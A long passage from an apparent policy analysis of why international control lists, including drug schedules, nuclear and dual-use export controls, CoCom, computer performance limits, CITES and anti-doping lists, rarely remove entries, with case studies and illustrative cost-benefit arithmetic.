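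The two kinds of committee might have differed over coca tea. Jelsma and Walsh roughly calculate that a trafficker would need about 700,000 tea bags to get one kilogram of cocaine. At Colombian shop prices, those would cost almost $90,000, over four times the wholesale price of a kilogram in Europe. A committee worried only about cocaine could have kept the bulk leaf under strict control and asked whether products like tea might move to a lighter schedule. WHO's committee did not weigh that option separately in its published reasons, which hints that something besides the risk of diversion shaped the outcome. That need not have been fear of blame, since WHO was short of money, the meeting was shorter than usual, and fourteen medical experts had a few days to review a mass of documents and three other substances.

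## How routine, limited attention and linked lists preserve old entries

WHO's experts studied coca leaf before deciding to keep it on the list. Most old entries never get that much attention, and an entry can stay in force for decades because nobody reviews it. People often call this institutional inertia. The term explains nothing if it only means that the entry stayed, so it is more useful to split it into steps that someone could check.

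### How an entry drops out of sight

A ministry that proposes a new entry has to defend it until the other governments accept it. After that, usually nobody is responsible for checking whether the entry is still needed. Evans found that the Nuclear Suppliers Group had no standard form for proposing a change before 2010 and had made its earlier changes in a very ad hoc way. The missile group's experts hold a summer meeting only if a member volunteers to host it.

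Wassenaar's proposal form, by contrast, has a section for a proposed review date. According to Bauer, Brockmann and colleagues in *The export control regimes*, Wassenaar is the only one of the four export control groups with a permanent secretariat, and it revises its lists the most. The secretariat may not be the reason for the frequent revisions, because Wassenaar's lists cover electronics, which go out of date faster than nerve agents do.

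When experts do meet, they spend most of their time on new dangers. Evans writes that proposals in the missile group are mainly about keeping up with new technology and with the ingenuity of buyers. Bauer and colleagues describe adjusting to technological developments as the main theme across all four groups in 2017. The information experts receive is skewed the same way, because customs officers report buyers who exploit gaps in the list, but nobody reports that a control has stopped nothing for ten years.

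No company makes an obsolete product, so none will ask for its removal from the list. The entries that matter least are therefore the least likely to be discussed. Officials could look for obsolete entries by counting licence applications. An entry with no applications in ten years might be obsolete, but it might also be deterring the buyers it was meant to stop.

Companies that still make a listed product may have adapted to the control, so they have less to gain from changing it. Suppose a manufacturer spent $2 million redesigning a pump so that its flow rate falls just below the listed limit. Before the redesign, a $100,000 campaign to raise the limit could have saved the company that $2 million. The control now costs it $20,000 a year in paperwork, so the same campaign would take five years to pay for itself even if it were certain to succeed.

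Governments can also help exporters without changing the list. In 2014 the US Commerce Department dropped certain licence requirements for exports to Mexico, Serbia and five other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Understandings Reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* (2014). A company that sold mostly to those countries then had less reason to ask for an item to be taken off the list. The idea that companies stop asking once they have adapted still rests more on reasoning than on evidence, and a survey of exporters would test it better.

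### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's review

The Nuclear Suppliers Group keeps two lists. Its Trigger List covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactor vessels. Exporting one triggers a requirement that the buyer's country accept international inspections. Its dual-use list covers industrial goods that could help someone make a nuclear weapon, such as certain machine tools and very strong steels.

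According to Evans, the Trigger List had remained largely unchanged since the 1970s and the dual-use list since the 1990s, though this slightly overstates the Trigger List's stability. VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* reports that the group clarified parts of the Trigger List in 1992 and 1993 to bring it up to date with the more detailed list of the Zangger Committee, another group of nuclear exporters. The same revision created the dual-use list, with about 65 items. But members had never systematically reviewed both lists.

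In 2009, a technical working group on enrichment suggested that the members review their control lists, partly because some of the limits in them were no longer relevant. The members agreed at their 2010 meeting in Christchurch. Their experts designed a proposal form to collect outside scientific evidence and information about the effect on non-nuclear trade. They met nine times, for about a week each time, and had roughly three hours in the official sessions for each of about 120 proposals.

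The reasons governments gave for their proposals, as listed by Evans, may help explain why so few were deletions. Governments cited new technology, consistency with other export control groups, loopholes found during enforcement, intelligence that countries were seeking uncontrolled equipment, and experience with sanctions. New technology and consistency can justify either tightening or loosening the list, but a loophole or an intelligence warning is nearly always a reason to tighten it.

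The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted 28 of its 54 approved changes at the final meeting, according to its *2013 Public statement Prague* (2013), so members must have settled the other 26 earlier. The group's *2012 Public statement Seattle* (2012) mentions approved changes on reactors and isotope separation. After the Prague meeting, the head of the Czech delegation said that the lists "are not static", Arms Control Today reported.

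Several participants told Evans that the review would now be continuous, though this was not in the public statement. Scheduled reviews are the usual remedy for inertia. The guidelines in an International Atomic Energy Agency circular, *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013), already provide for a review every five years of the arrangements for exporting enrichment technology.

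### What the 54 changes did

Evans says the review did not produce very many decontrols, but neither Evans nor the group's closing statement gives the number of the 54 changes that removed or loosened a control.

American regulators had to copy the changes into their own rules, and their notices partly show what changed. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's notice in the Federal Register (2014) replaces whole sections of the Trigger List without marking which items were removed. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains changes to the dual-use list one by one, often giving the old and new limits.

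| Item | Controlled before | Controlled after |
|---|---|---|
| Filament-winding machines | For rotors 75 to 400 mm wide and at least 600 mm long | For tubes 75 to 650 mm wide and at least 300 mm long |
| Maraging steel, a very strong alloy | Tensile strength of 2,050 megapascals or more | 1,950 megapascals or more |
| Copper vapour lasers | Average power of 40 watts or more | 30 watts or more |
| Hydrogen distillation columns | At least 1 m wide and 5 m long | At least 30 cm wide and 4 m long |
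| High-velocity guns | Projectile speed of 2 km per second or more | 1.5 km per second or more |
| Firing sets for detonators | No side over 25.4 cm, weight under 25 kg | No side over 30 cm, weight under 30 kg |

In all six cases, the new limits cover more equipment than the old ones. The members also added entries for a type of vacuum pump, vessels for containing test explosions, certain rhenium parts, electrical conductors for detonators, and software that can raise the performance of frequency changers.

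Members have deleted at least one whole entry, removing ammonia synthesis converters from the dual-use list in 2012. But the Trigger List still covers converters specially designed for making heavy water by one process, so the deletion may have freed very little equipment from control. Members also deleted one category of mass spectrometer while rewriting the one next to it, and it is hard to tell whether that weakened control.

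A count of deletions in later revisions would have the same problem. The IAEA, which circulates the group's documents, reports that members deleted a dual-use entry for certain columns used to make heavy water because they had already widened the matching Trigger List entry. Like the Rotterdam deletions, this one did not end the control.

Rewordings can be even harder to classify, because one change can both loosen and tighten a control. In the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023), the entry for platinised catalysts, which are used in making heavy water, gains the words "wet-proofed" and "upgrading". The first addition removes the control on catalysts that are not waterproofed, and the second extends it to catalysts for another use. Someone could compare the lists from before and after the 2010–2013 review line by line and classify each change as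 loosening, tightening or both, but the lists would not show which deletion proposals had failed.

### One item on several lists

An item removed from one control list stays controlled if another list still includes it. According to Evans, the Australia Group usually lets the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention act first and then adjusts its own list to match. If a change is urgent and the treaty's parties cannot agree, the group is likely to try to agree on it alone. Urgent changes are nearly always additions, so a new control can start on either list. Removing a chemical that is on both lists would normally require the treaty's parties to act first, then the group to agree by consensus, and then each member to change its national rules. Governments outside the group that had copied its list would also have to update their copies.

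Suppose four separate bodies each maintain a control list, and each has a 70 per cent chance of approving any change, whether an addition or a removal. If a chemical is on all four lists, the chance that all four bodies remove it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. If it is on none of them, the chance that at least one body adds it is over 99 per cent. The combined system is strongly biased towards control even though no single body favours additions, because one listing is enough to impose some control, while every listing has to be removed to end it. Real lists are less independent, since one body often follows another, and a listing in one country controls much less than a listing in a treaty.

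A national control can outlast the international control it implements. The Nuclear Suppliers Group removed ammonia converters from its list in June 2012, but American exporters remained subject to the US control until August 2014. The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with the group's changes in a batch, and there is no sign that anyone in Washington wanted to keep the control.

New controls were delayed as well. The vacuum pumps that the group added in June 2012 entered the American rules on the same day that the converters left them. The same batch of changes included a licensing factor that the group had agreed on in 2005. Such delays still occur. According to WorldECR's *US amends EAR to conform with export controls agreed with NSG* (2023), the United States adopted changes from 2019 and 2022 only in August 2023. Slow copying therefore keeps old entries in force for a few years,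 but it delays additions equally and cannot explain why an entry lasts for decades.

A government may also choose to keep a deleted item on its national list. The group's dual-use guidelines, published in a second IAEA document titled *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Czech Republic* (2013), preserve that freedom. An international deletion therefore allows governments to drop a control but does not oblige them to.

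Linked entries can become inconsistent even when one group maintains both lists. During the review, members raised the maximum diameter of the gas centrifuges on the Trigger List from 400 to 650 mm. The dual-use list has a separate entry for composite tubes, which can serve as centrifuge rotors. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a later amendment brought the diameters of these tubes into line and also took account of changes made in 2022, so the mismatch had lasted about nine years or more. The amendment also limited the entry to thin-walled tubes. Until then, the entry had been too narrow for the new centrifuge sizes and too broad in covering thick-walled tubes.

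### Inertia or caution

Some entries that look forgotten are there on purpose. The Australia Group's warning list includes the tetanus bacterium, which lives in soil all over the world. The group evidently considered this and kept the entry anyway. A footnote, which Evans quotes, acknowledges how widespread the organism is but says it deserves caution because past weapons programmes acquired it.

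The nuclear review helps compare inertia and blame avoidance as explanations for why entries stay. If entries stay only because nobody looks at them, a review with staff and a deadline should produce many removals. If officials fear blame, they will keep entries even after reviewing them, so proposals for removal will fail or never be made. The review had experts and an end point, but it is unclear whether members set the date in advance.

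On removals, the review supports the blame-avoidance prediction better. Neglect had clearly held back change in general, since members approved 54 changes once they started looking, but few of these were decontrols. Evans says this was because members wanted the lists to remain "non-proliferation proof" and thought licensing officers could deal with any economic harm. They dropped a control only when the listing itself burdened industry, and commercial concerns never prevented them from settling a proposal.

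This support is weak, because the group approved about 45 per cent of all proposals. If five of them were deletions (Evans says only "a few"), the same approval rate would have produced about two decontrols. A handful of decontrols is therefore no evidence that members judged deletions more harshly than other changes. There were few decontrols because governments proposed few, and the record does not show whether they feared blame or thought the old controls were still worth having. They had good reason to think the controls were worth having, because a centrifuge built to a 1970s design can still enrich uranium.

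## Lists that became shorter or looser

The nuclear suppliers ended few controls, mainly because their governments proposed few deletions. In other cases, someone proposed deletions and the controls ended. CoCom, the Cold War export control group that Wassenaar replaced, made the biggest cuts. It dropped at least a quarter of its industrial list at a single meeting in 1990 and rewrote the rest within a year.

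### CoCom's cuts of 1990 and 1991

CoCom kept three unpublished lists, for atomic items, munitions and industrial goods with military uses. It also ruled on individual sales, so a French firm that wanted to sell a listed computer to China needed CoCom's approval as well as its own government's. *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (Grimmett, 2006) notes that the consensus rule gave every member a veto over such sales, and that the United States was the member most likely to use it.

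The industrial list had shrunk before. Evans records significant reductions in 1954 and 1958, then about twenty years in which the list hardly changed, although trade was growing and members kept asking for exceptions. For much of the Cold War, the United States held that anything that strengthened the Soviet economy also strengthened the Soviet army. Most European members wanted to control only goods of direct military use. When the Europeans got their way, the text of the list often became longer even though it covered less, because a narrow control takes more words to describe than a broad one.

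In January 1988, before the Berlin Wall fell, members agreed to remove some items from the list, including less sophisticated computers, and to spend more on policing the rest, as Lachica and Browning (1988) reported in *West Tightens Technology-Export Rules But Shortens List of Controlled Products*.

The large cuts followed the collapse of communist governments in Eastern Europe. President George H. W. Bush ordered a review of the controls in January 1990. In February, CoCom's executive committee told its working groups to prepare looser rules for machine tools, telecommunications and computers by June, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament. In May, Fitzwater (1990), the White House press secretary, announced that the United States would propose dropping 30 of the industrial list's 120 categories and narrowing 13 more.

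A British Foreign Office official had a more radical idea. According to the US National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the official thought that trimming the old list from the top down was too cumbersome, and wanted a new "core list" of no more than 12 categories, built from the bottom up. Items stayed on the old list unless every member agreed to remove them, whereas an item would need a reason to be included on the new one. According to the same study, defence and intelligence agencies had faced no significant constraint on how many items they could control, and so had an incentive to list almost anything. A cap on categories would at least make them choose which items to include.

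An answer in Hansard (1990) reports that CoCom met in Paris on 6 and 7 June 1990 and agreed to delete 30 items on 1 July, loosen the controls in three priority sectors and then replace the whole industrial list with a core list.

Other sources give a higher number of deletions. The Los Angeles Times (1990) counted 38 categories, and Tech Monitor, a trade publication, counted 38 out of 116. The White House later described the June decision as a 33 per cent cut, which fits 38 out of 116 better than 30 out of 120 (25 per cent). In May 1991 a British minister said that 80 items remained (Hansard, 1991), close to the 78 that would be left after removing 38 from 116. The extra eight deletions may have come from the revisions to the priority sectors, which the British answer described separately. Because CoCom never published its lists, it is safest to say that it removed at least 30 items and probably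 38.

The members agreed on the core list on 23 May 1991, 16 months after the review began, and planned to apply it from September. Fitzwater (1991) called the list a further 50 per cent reduction. If that reduction was measured the same way as the earlier one-third cut, about a third of the original controls survived (0.67 × 0.5). The number of headings fell by more, from 80 items to 10 categories, but only because each new category covered many goods. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Ease High-Tech Ban Against Soviets*, the freed goods included most 32-bit microprocessors and all dynamic memory chips.

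Fitzwater said the cuts were made because the strategic situation had changed and because technology had spread so widely that some of the controls were obsolete. Controls on personal computers had been obsolete for years without prompting a cut on this scale, which suggests that the strategic change mattered more. That change also led the government that had most often wanted strict controls to propose the cut itself, which made consensus among the 17 states much easier to reach.

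As part of the 1991 agreement, the members said that each would keep national controls on dropped goods that might help someone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. An incident in the summer of 1990 had shown why they might need this precaution. An American company, Consarc, was about to ship high-performance furnaces to Iraq. According to testimony by the Wisconsin Project, which campaigns against the spread of such weapons, the White House had to step in because CoCom and the United States had both decontrolled the furnaces on 1 July. The testimony, *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts*, credits luck with stopping the shipment. It also makes the sweeping claim that almost all of the thirty dropped categories could help make nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, though the group has a position to defend.

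### A thousandfold rise in the computer limit

The export limit on computers is the closest precedent for a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which an AI model falls under a rule. From August 1991 to April 2006, the limit used a measure called composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Exporters calculated this figure from a machine's design, without running a test. An Intel 386, a common office chip of the late 1980s, had a rating of about 6 MTOPS.

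*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces how American governments raised the performance limit above which an exporter needed a licence to sell a computer abroad. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country, and the later figures here are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
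| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

*Export Controls* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counts seven revisions to the limit since 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase. The limit doubled about once a year over the ten years in the table.

Part of this rise only kept the control from getting stricter, because a fixed limit covers more ordinary products each year as technology improves. New desktop computers in 2004 ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so under the 1994 limit almost every office in China would have needed an American licence to replace its machines. Each increase still loosened the control by releasing machines that had been covered the day before, even if governments were no more relaxed about the most powerful computers than in 1992.

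The last increase began with an August 2001 letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. President George W. Bush announced the new limit in January 2002, and it took effect in March. A law for the 1998 budget year required him to tell Congress how available such computers were abroad, what military uses they had and how those uses would affect national security.

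His report said that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors, which came close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available by early 2002, and named ten manufacturers. GAO contacted all ten and found that only one was making them. The claim had come from the industry, and the Commerce Department had not commissioned its own study of foreign availability. The old limit had also restricted little trade. In 2001 the department received 16 licence applications for computers at or above it and approved 15.

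The report contained even less analysis of security. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's own computing needs, yet the report did not assess what China or Russia might do with them. Defense officials told GAO that the government had based the limit on the market and on what it thought it could control.

The State Department admitted gaps in the report but had a better argument than the one about servers, which was that buyers could link many small, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that did the work of a large one. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) had already made this point, finding clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS when the limit was 28,000. But a Defense Department analysis of October 2001 concluded that a cluster could not match a single high-performance machine, and clusters took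 a lot of work to run. The case for a higher limit was therefore respectable, but the evidence the President sent to Congress did not make that case.

The decision also bypassed the consensus rule, because the United States raised its limit while the other Wassenaar members still had one of 28,000 MTOPS, despite the understanding that members do not drop below the shared list. State Department officials feared this would make later agreements harder. A shared minimum is weaker when the leading producer ignores it, and in this case the group followed within a year, adopting 190,000 MTOPS in its December 2002 revisions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003).

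### Why governments replaced the measure

Governments found it much easier to raise the MTOPS threshold than to replace MTOPS with another measure. A study by Stanford researchers for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded in 1995 that MTOPS had become a poor basis for export controls, but governments kept using it for another decade.

The figure depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast the machine fetched data from memory or moved it between processors. It also counted short, simple operations that cheap chips performed in large numbers for sound and video. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says this could overstate a machine's scientific power by as much as a factor of two. The measure arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a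 whole row of numbers and were more useful for weapons research. Calculating the figure could require a manufacturer's secrets, and even then experts did not always agree on the result.

The new measure, adjusted peak performance, counts only additions and multiplications of long (64-bit) numbers. For a machine with *n* processors, the formula is

APP = *W*₁*R*₁ + *W*₂*R*₂ + … + *Wₙ**Rₙ*

where *R* is the number of such operations a processor can perform per second, in trillions, and *W* is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The weights roughly reflect how much of their theoretical speed the two kinds achieve in practice. The result is in weighted teraflops, and the first limit was 0.75.

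The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) calculates scores for several machines. One ordinary processor runs at 2.6 billion cycles per second and completes two operations per cycle, which gives 0.0052 teraflops, or 0.00156 after weighting. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 processors of that speed, joined by Cray's own network, scores about 1.6 and needs a licence. A cluster with the same number of processors, in 256 four-processor servers connected by ordinary Ethernet, scores 0.00624 because the rules count only one server in a cluster that uses a standard network.

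The drafters knew about this gap, which also existed under the old measure. They chose to control special-order machines, which few companies made, and not machines that anyone could assemble from parts. The bureau says that the 0.75 limit took account of Chinese clusters already among the 500 fastest computers in the world. This foreign availability was on the public record, which made it a stronger basis for loosening the control than the industry's forecast had been in 2001.

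An advisory committee of industry and government experts wrote the formula. The United States and Japan proposed it in April 2005, and Wassenaar's members accepted it unanimously that December. The American rule followed in April 2006, twelve months after the proposal. Members raised the new limit again at their 2009 plenary, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, and then in 2011 and 2015. American exporters had to wait longer than others for some of these changes because the President first had to report to Congress, which took 14 months after the 2009 decision.

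Other figures in the same American rules did not rise. One clause on how quickly officials must process applications still used 500 MTOPS, which the bureau admits it had "repeatedly overlooked" while the main limit rose. A separate anti-terrorism control began at 6 MTOPS, the level of the Intel 386, and the 2006 rule converted it to 0.00001 weighted teraflops without raising it. Industry had watched the main limit closely and asked for each increase. The overlooked figure is good evidence of inertia, but the anti-terrorism figure is less clear because Washington may have wanted to keep nearly every computer from the states concerned.

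### Smaller cases

Vicuñas are wild relatives of the llama with extremely fine wool. Hunters had reduced them to several thousand animals by the 1960s, and CITES has listed them since 1975. In 1987, twelve years after the listing, the parties moved certain populations in Peru and Chile to the less restrictive Appendix II, so that people there could sell cloth made from wool shorn from live animals. The two governments had requested the change, citing the recovery in numbers, and it needed a two-thirds majority.

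In Measure 4 (2006), the Antarctic Treaty's members agreed by consensus to remove fur seals from the list of specially protected species, where they had been for about forty years. The Scientific Committee on Antarctic Research, which advises the treaty's meetings, had requested the change. Sealers had almost exterminated the Antarctic fur seal in the nineteenth century, but by 2006 there were millions. Nobody was waiting to sell fur seals when they came off the list, and killing one in Antarctica still requires a permit.

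The World Anti-Doping Agency issues a new list of banned substances every year, and the list is also an annex to a UNESCO convention. Under the convention, a change stands unless two thirds of the parties object within 45 days, so a removal needs no more support than an addition. The agency dropped glycerol from the 2018 list after research showed that it had little effect on the volume of an athlete's blood plasma. It also dropped alcohol, which had been banned during competition in four sports, and left its regulation to those sports' federations.

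In 2025, the parties to the Stockholm Convention added an exemption for uses of the plastic additive UV-328 in aircraft, only two years after listing the chemical. Their rules allow a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. In 1999, about two and a half years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, its parties ended the waiting period for small medical shipments of saxitoxin, using the procedure for changes to which nobody objects. The loosening was narrow, because governments still had to report each transfer by the time it happened. Both changes seem to correct rules that restricted a use the drafters had not provided for, and they are weak evidence of what happens to an entry after thirty years.

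In December 2020 the Commission on Narcotic Drugs voted by 27 to 25, with one abstention, to take cannabis out of Schedule IV and leave it in Schedule I.

### Five possible causes

| Case | Organised users | Measurable criterion | Foreign availability | Political break | Regular reissue of the whole list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1990–1991 | Yes | For some goods | Yes | Yes | No, one rewrite |
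| Computer limit, 1994–2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes overstated | No | No |
| Vicuña, 1987 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fur seals, 2006 | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anti-doping list, 2018 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| UV-328, 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Saxitoxin, 1999 | Partly | No | No | No | No |

None of the factors in the table was present in every case. Organised users come closest, but the fur seal case shows that a list can shrink or loosen without them if a scientific body is responsible for checking and a census can settle the question. A measurable criterion also helps, because it lets governments loosen a control gradually. For example, they could raise the supercomputer limit from 20,000 to 28,000 MTOPS without declaring that supercomputers were harmless.

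In most of these cases, some control remained afterwards, such as the permit for killing seals, the rule on live-shorn wool, or CoCom members' national controls on weapons-related goods. An official who proposes such a change can point to the remaining control if something goes wrong, which should reduce the risk of blame. Glycerol is an exception, but a mistake about it was unlikely to cause a disaster.

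These cases are all successes, so they are not enough to establish why the lists became shorter or looser. Organised users were present in most of them, but that would not be evidence that such users helped if they were also present in every failed attempt.

One attempt to loosen the controls on computers failed. In January 2001 President Clinton said he favoured ending export controls on high-performance computers, but the law for the 1998 budget year required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal of those provisions by 217 votes to 207. The successful increase of the year before had involved the same industry, numerical limit and argument about foreign availability. One difference is that the President could make the increase himself, and it left a limit in place. The repeal needed a majority of legislators and would have removed statutory safeguards.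 The vote is limited evidence, however, because six members changing sides would have reversed the result.

Other requests failed despite sharing some features with the successful ones. In 2010 Tanzania and Zambia asked the CITES parties to move their elephants to the less strict appendix, and the conference rejected both requests. Both countries had population counts and an interest in selling ivory, much as Peru and Chile had with vicuña wool. Unlike wool, however, tusks can be sold only after the animal is dead, and legal ivory can hide illegal ivory. Bolivia's request on coca leaf also failed, despite support from organised users and a long scientific review. The World Anti-Doping Agency reviewed cannabis in 2022 after several requests to reconsider the ban, and kept it on the next annual list. Annual reissue guarantees a regular opportunity to remove items, but the people who write the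 list can still decide to keep them.

CoCom's own history is the most useful comparison because the group, the voting rule and many of the goods stayed the same. For some twenty years after 1958, European governments and exporters wanted a shorter list and did not get one. They got a modest promise in 1988, as relations with Moscow improved, and large cuts within two years after the Berlin Wall fell. This is reasonable evidence that the political break was decisive, at least for the size and speed of CoCom's cuts. Such a break cannot explain the other six cases, in which no enemy had disappeared.

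## What an outdated entry costs and when permanence is justified

The end of the Cold War made it obvious that much of CoCom's list no longer served its purpose. For most entries, no event makes this so clear, so governments need another way to decide when to remove one. A simple rule is to keep an entry as long as the harm its control is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the control. A control may prevent little harm, even for a very dangerous item, if buyers can easily get the item elsewhere.

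### Two examples with invented numbers

Suppose a ban on a persistent pesticide prevents $50 million of harm a year and costs farmers $8 million. The pesticide stays just as toxic, and factories would make it again if the ban ended, so the ban is as worth keeping in its fiftieth year as in its first. The case for it may even get stronger as farmers find cheaper replacements and the ban costs them less. If the replacements get so good that nobody would go back to the pesticide, the ban's benefits and costs both fall to almost nothing, and there is little to gain from removing it.

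Suppose an export control on an infrared sensor prevents $40 million of harm in its first year and costs exporters $8 million a year. As foreign suppliers enter the market, the harm the control prevents falls by 20 per cent a year. Better defences against the sensor would have a similar effect.

| Year | Harm prevented ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0 | 8 | 32.0 |
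| 4 | 20.5 | 8 | 12.5 |
| 8 | 8.4 | 8 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 6.7 | 8 | −1.3 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 8 | −7.4 |

Governments should drop this control after the eighth year, by which time it has produced a total net benefit of about $102 million. If they keep it through the twentieth year, they lose about $65 million of that.

Governments can usually downgrade an entry to lighter controls instead of leaving it unchanged or deleting it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, they may transfer a Schedule 1 chemical only to other parties and only for a few purposes. Schedule 3 includes chemicals used in plastics and cosmetics. According to the OPCW, governments may export Schedule 3 chemicals even to states outside the treaty if the buyer's government certifies how they will be used. Downgrading can therefore remove much of the burden of an entry while keeping some of the protection.

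### When it pays to wait

The simple rule can lead to removing an entry too early if a mistake would be permanent. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) that it can be worth giving up some benefit to postpone an irreversible step when better information is expected.

Suppose a control costs $2 million a year, so keeping it for another 20 years would cost $40 million. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that the item is still dangerous, in which case removing the control would do $300 million of damage. The expected cost of removing it now is $30 million, so the simple rule favours removal. But if a study will settle the question in two years, waiting for it costs $4 million, plus a 10 per cent chance of having to pay for the control for another 18 years. The expected cost of waiting is therefore $4 million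 + 0.1 × $36 million, or $7.6 million, which is much less than the cost of either keeping the control for all 20 years or removing it now.

The answer changes if governments can correct a mistake. If they could relist the item after one year and $15 million of damage, removing it immediately would have an expected cost of only 0.1 × ($15 million + $38 million), or $5.3 million. The answer also changes if nobody is doing the study, because two more years of control would then cost $4 million and produce no new information.

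If the parties decide by consensus, one government could block relisting, which could make a removal permanent even when the resulting damage is reversible. The parties could avoid this by suspending an entry for, say, five years, after which it would return unless they agreed to delete it.

Keeping a control can also do irreversible harm. When a patient dies because a hospital could not get an anaesthetic, the loss is as permanent as the extinction of a species, so uncertainty alone is not always a reason to delay removing a control.

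### Costs under the drug conventions

The 1961 drug convention imposes substantial paperwork. UNODC explains that governments must license everyone in the trade, separately authorise each import and export of most listed drugs, and submit estimates of future needs, which then limit the quantities allowed. Many governments go further than the treaty requires. Some have allowed doctors to prescribe only a few days' supply of morphine at a time.

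The largest measured gap is in pain relief. A Lancet commission led by Felicia Knaul (2017) used national reports to calculate that the world distributed 298.5 tonnes of opioids a year, in morphine equivalent, between 2010 and 2013, of which low-income countries received 0.1 tonnes. The treaty applies to rich and poor countries alike, so it cannot by itself explain the difference. National rules, money and doctors' training must account for most of it, although small health ministries probably find the treaty's paperwork harder to handle than large ones do.

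A change made in 2014 comes closer to isolating the effect of national law. The United States moved painkillers that combine hydrocodone with another drug to a stricter national schedule, while hydrocodone's place in the treaty stayed the same. Prescriptions for these painkillers fell by 22 per cent, or 26.3 million, between the twelve months before the change and the twelve months after it, mostly because the stricter schedule does not allow refills (Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton 2016). This is evidence that national scheduling can greatly change how much of a drug patients get. The fall does not measure harm to patients, because American doctors had been prescribing too many opioids and the government wanted a reduction.

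Most of the evidence on how listing a drug affects research is testimony. David Nutt's team at Imperial College London gave psilocybin, the active compound in magic mushrooms, to twelve people with depression. Nutt told the Guardian in 2016 that 32 months had passed between the grant and the first dose, and that the drug cost £1,500 per patient when it might have cost £30. Psilocybin is in Schedule I of the 1971 convention, which allows research only by authorised people in establishments that the government controls or has approved. Some of the delay therefore stems from the treaty, but Britain designed its own licensing system. Nutt is a prominent critic of drug laws, and his account has no comparison group.

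### Costs under export controls

*Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a report by a panel of the US National Academies, estimated that national security export controls directly cost the US economy $9.3 billion in 1985. The panel drew partly on a survey of companies, 52 per cent of which reported losing sales mainly because of the controls.

Most of that cost probably came from American rules rather than the list the United States shared with its allies. Lost sales to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of the total, compared with $1.4 billion for lost sales to the Soviet bloc and $0.5 billion for companies' paperwork. A West German buyer had reason to switch from an American supplier to a French one when Washington took longer over licences or demanded a say in where the goods went next, as it often did. The shared list gave the buyer no such reason, because France applied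 it too.

The estimate may overstate what outdated entries cost, because companies that dislike controls have an incentive to blame them for lost sales, and because the total includes losses from entries that still served their purpose. Licence statistics, such as those for powerful computers in 2001, can understate the cost because they miss customers who went elsewhere without applying.

### Does permanence make governments resist new entries?

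A less visible problem arises if governments refuse to add an item because they expect never to be able to remove it. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos provides the theory in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001). In her model, states do not know in advance how the gains from an agreement will be divided. They can reduce the risk by agreeing for a limited period and renegotiating once they have seen how the agreement works, as long as renegotiation isn't too burdensome.

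Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a listing will cost it $4 million a year and a 40 per cent chance that it will gain $5 million a year. On average it loses $0.4 million a year, so it refuses a permanent listing. If it could end the listing after five years, it would lose an average of $2 million over that time and then keep the listing only if it was gaining. A 40 per cent chance of gaining $5 million a year for the next 25 years is worth $50 million on average, so it would accept. But it could also use that right to end a control that other countries still needed.

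Koremenos's main case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The American and Soviet draft of 1967 had no end date. Italy and other states without nuclear weapons objected to renouncing them forever, and the final text set a term of 25 years, after which the parties would decide how long to extend it. The limited term made the treaty easier to accept, and it did not stop the parties from extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995.

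### Chrysotile asbestos

If the same thing happens with control lists, we would expect governments that block a listing to object to its permanence, and a temporary version to win some of them over. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, is a good test. The Rotterdam parties agreed in 2006 that it met the criteria for listing, but they have failed to list it at ten conferences in a row. The Rotterdam Convention's *Chrysotile asbestos* records the deferrals up to 2023. The tenth came in 2025, when six parties objected.

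In 2011, the European Union proposed something close to a temporary listing for chrysotile. Exporters would have followed the consent procedure voluntarily, and only until the next conference. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–24 June 2011* (2011), from IISD's reporting service, reports that some delegates feared a precedent for other chemicals. Several developing countries feared it would create obligations in practice, although a UN legal adviser assured them that it would have no legal consequences. Several parties opposed the idea, and it went no further. Canada, which opposed listing chrysotile, said it was ready to work on a voluntary procedure. But the European proposal was both voluntary and temporary, so Canada's interest doesn't show that the end date mattered.

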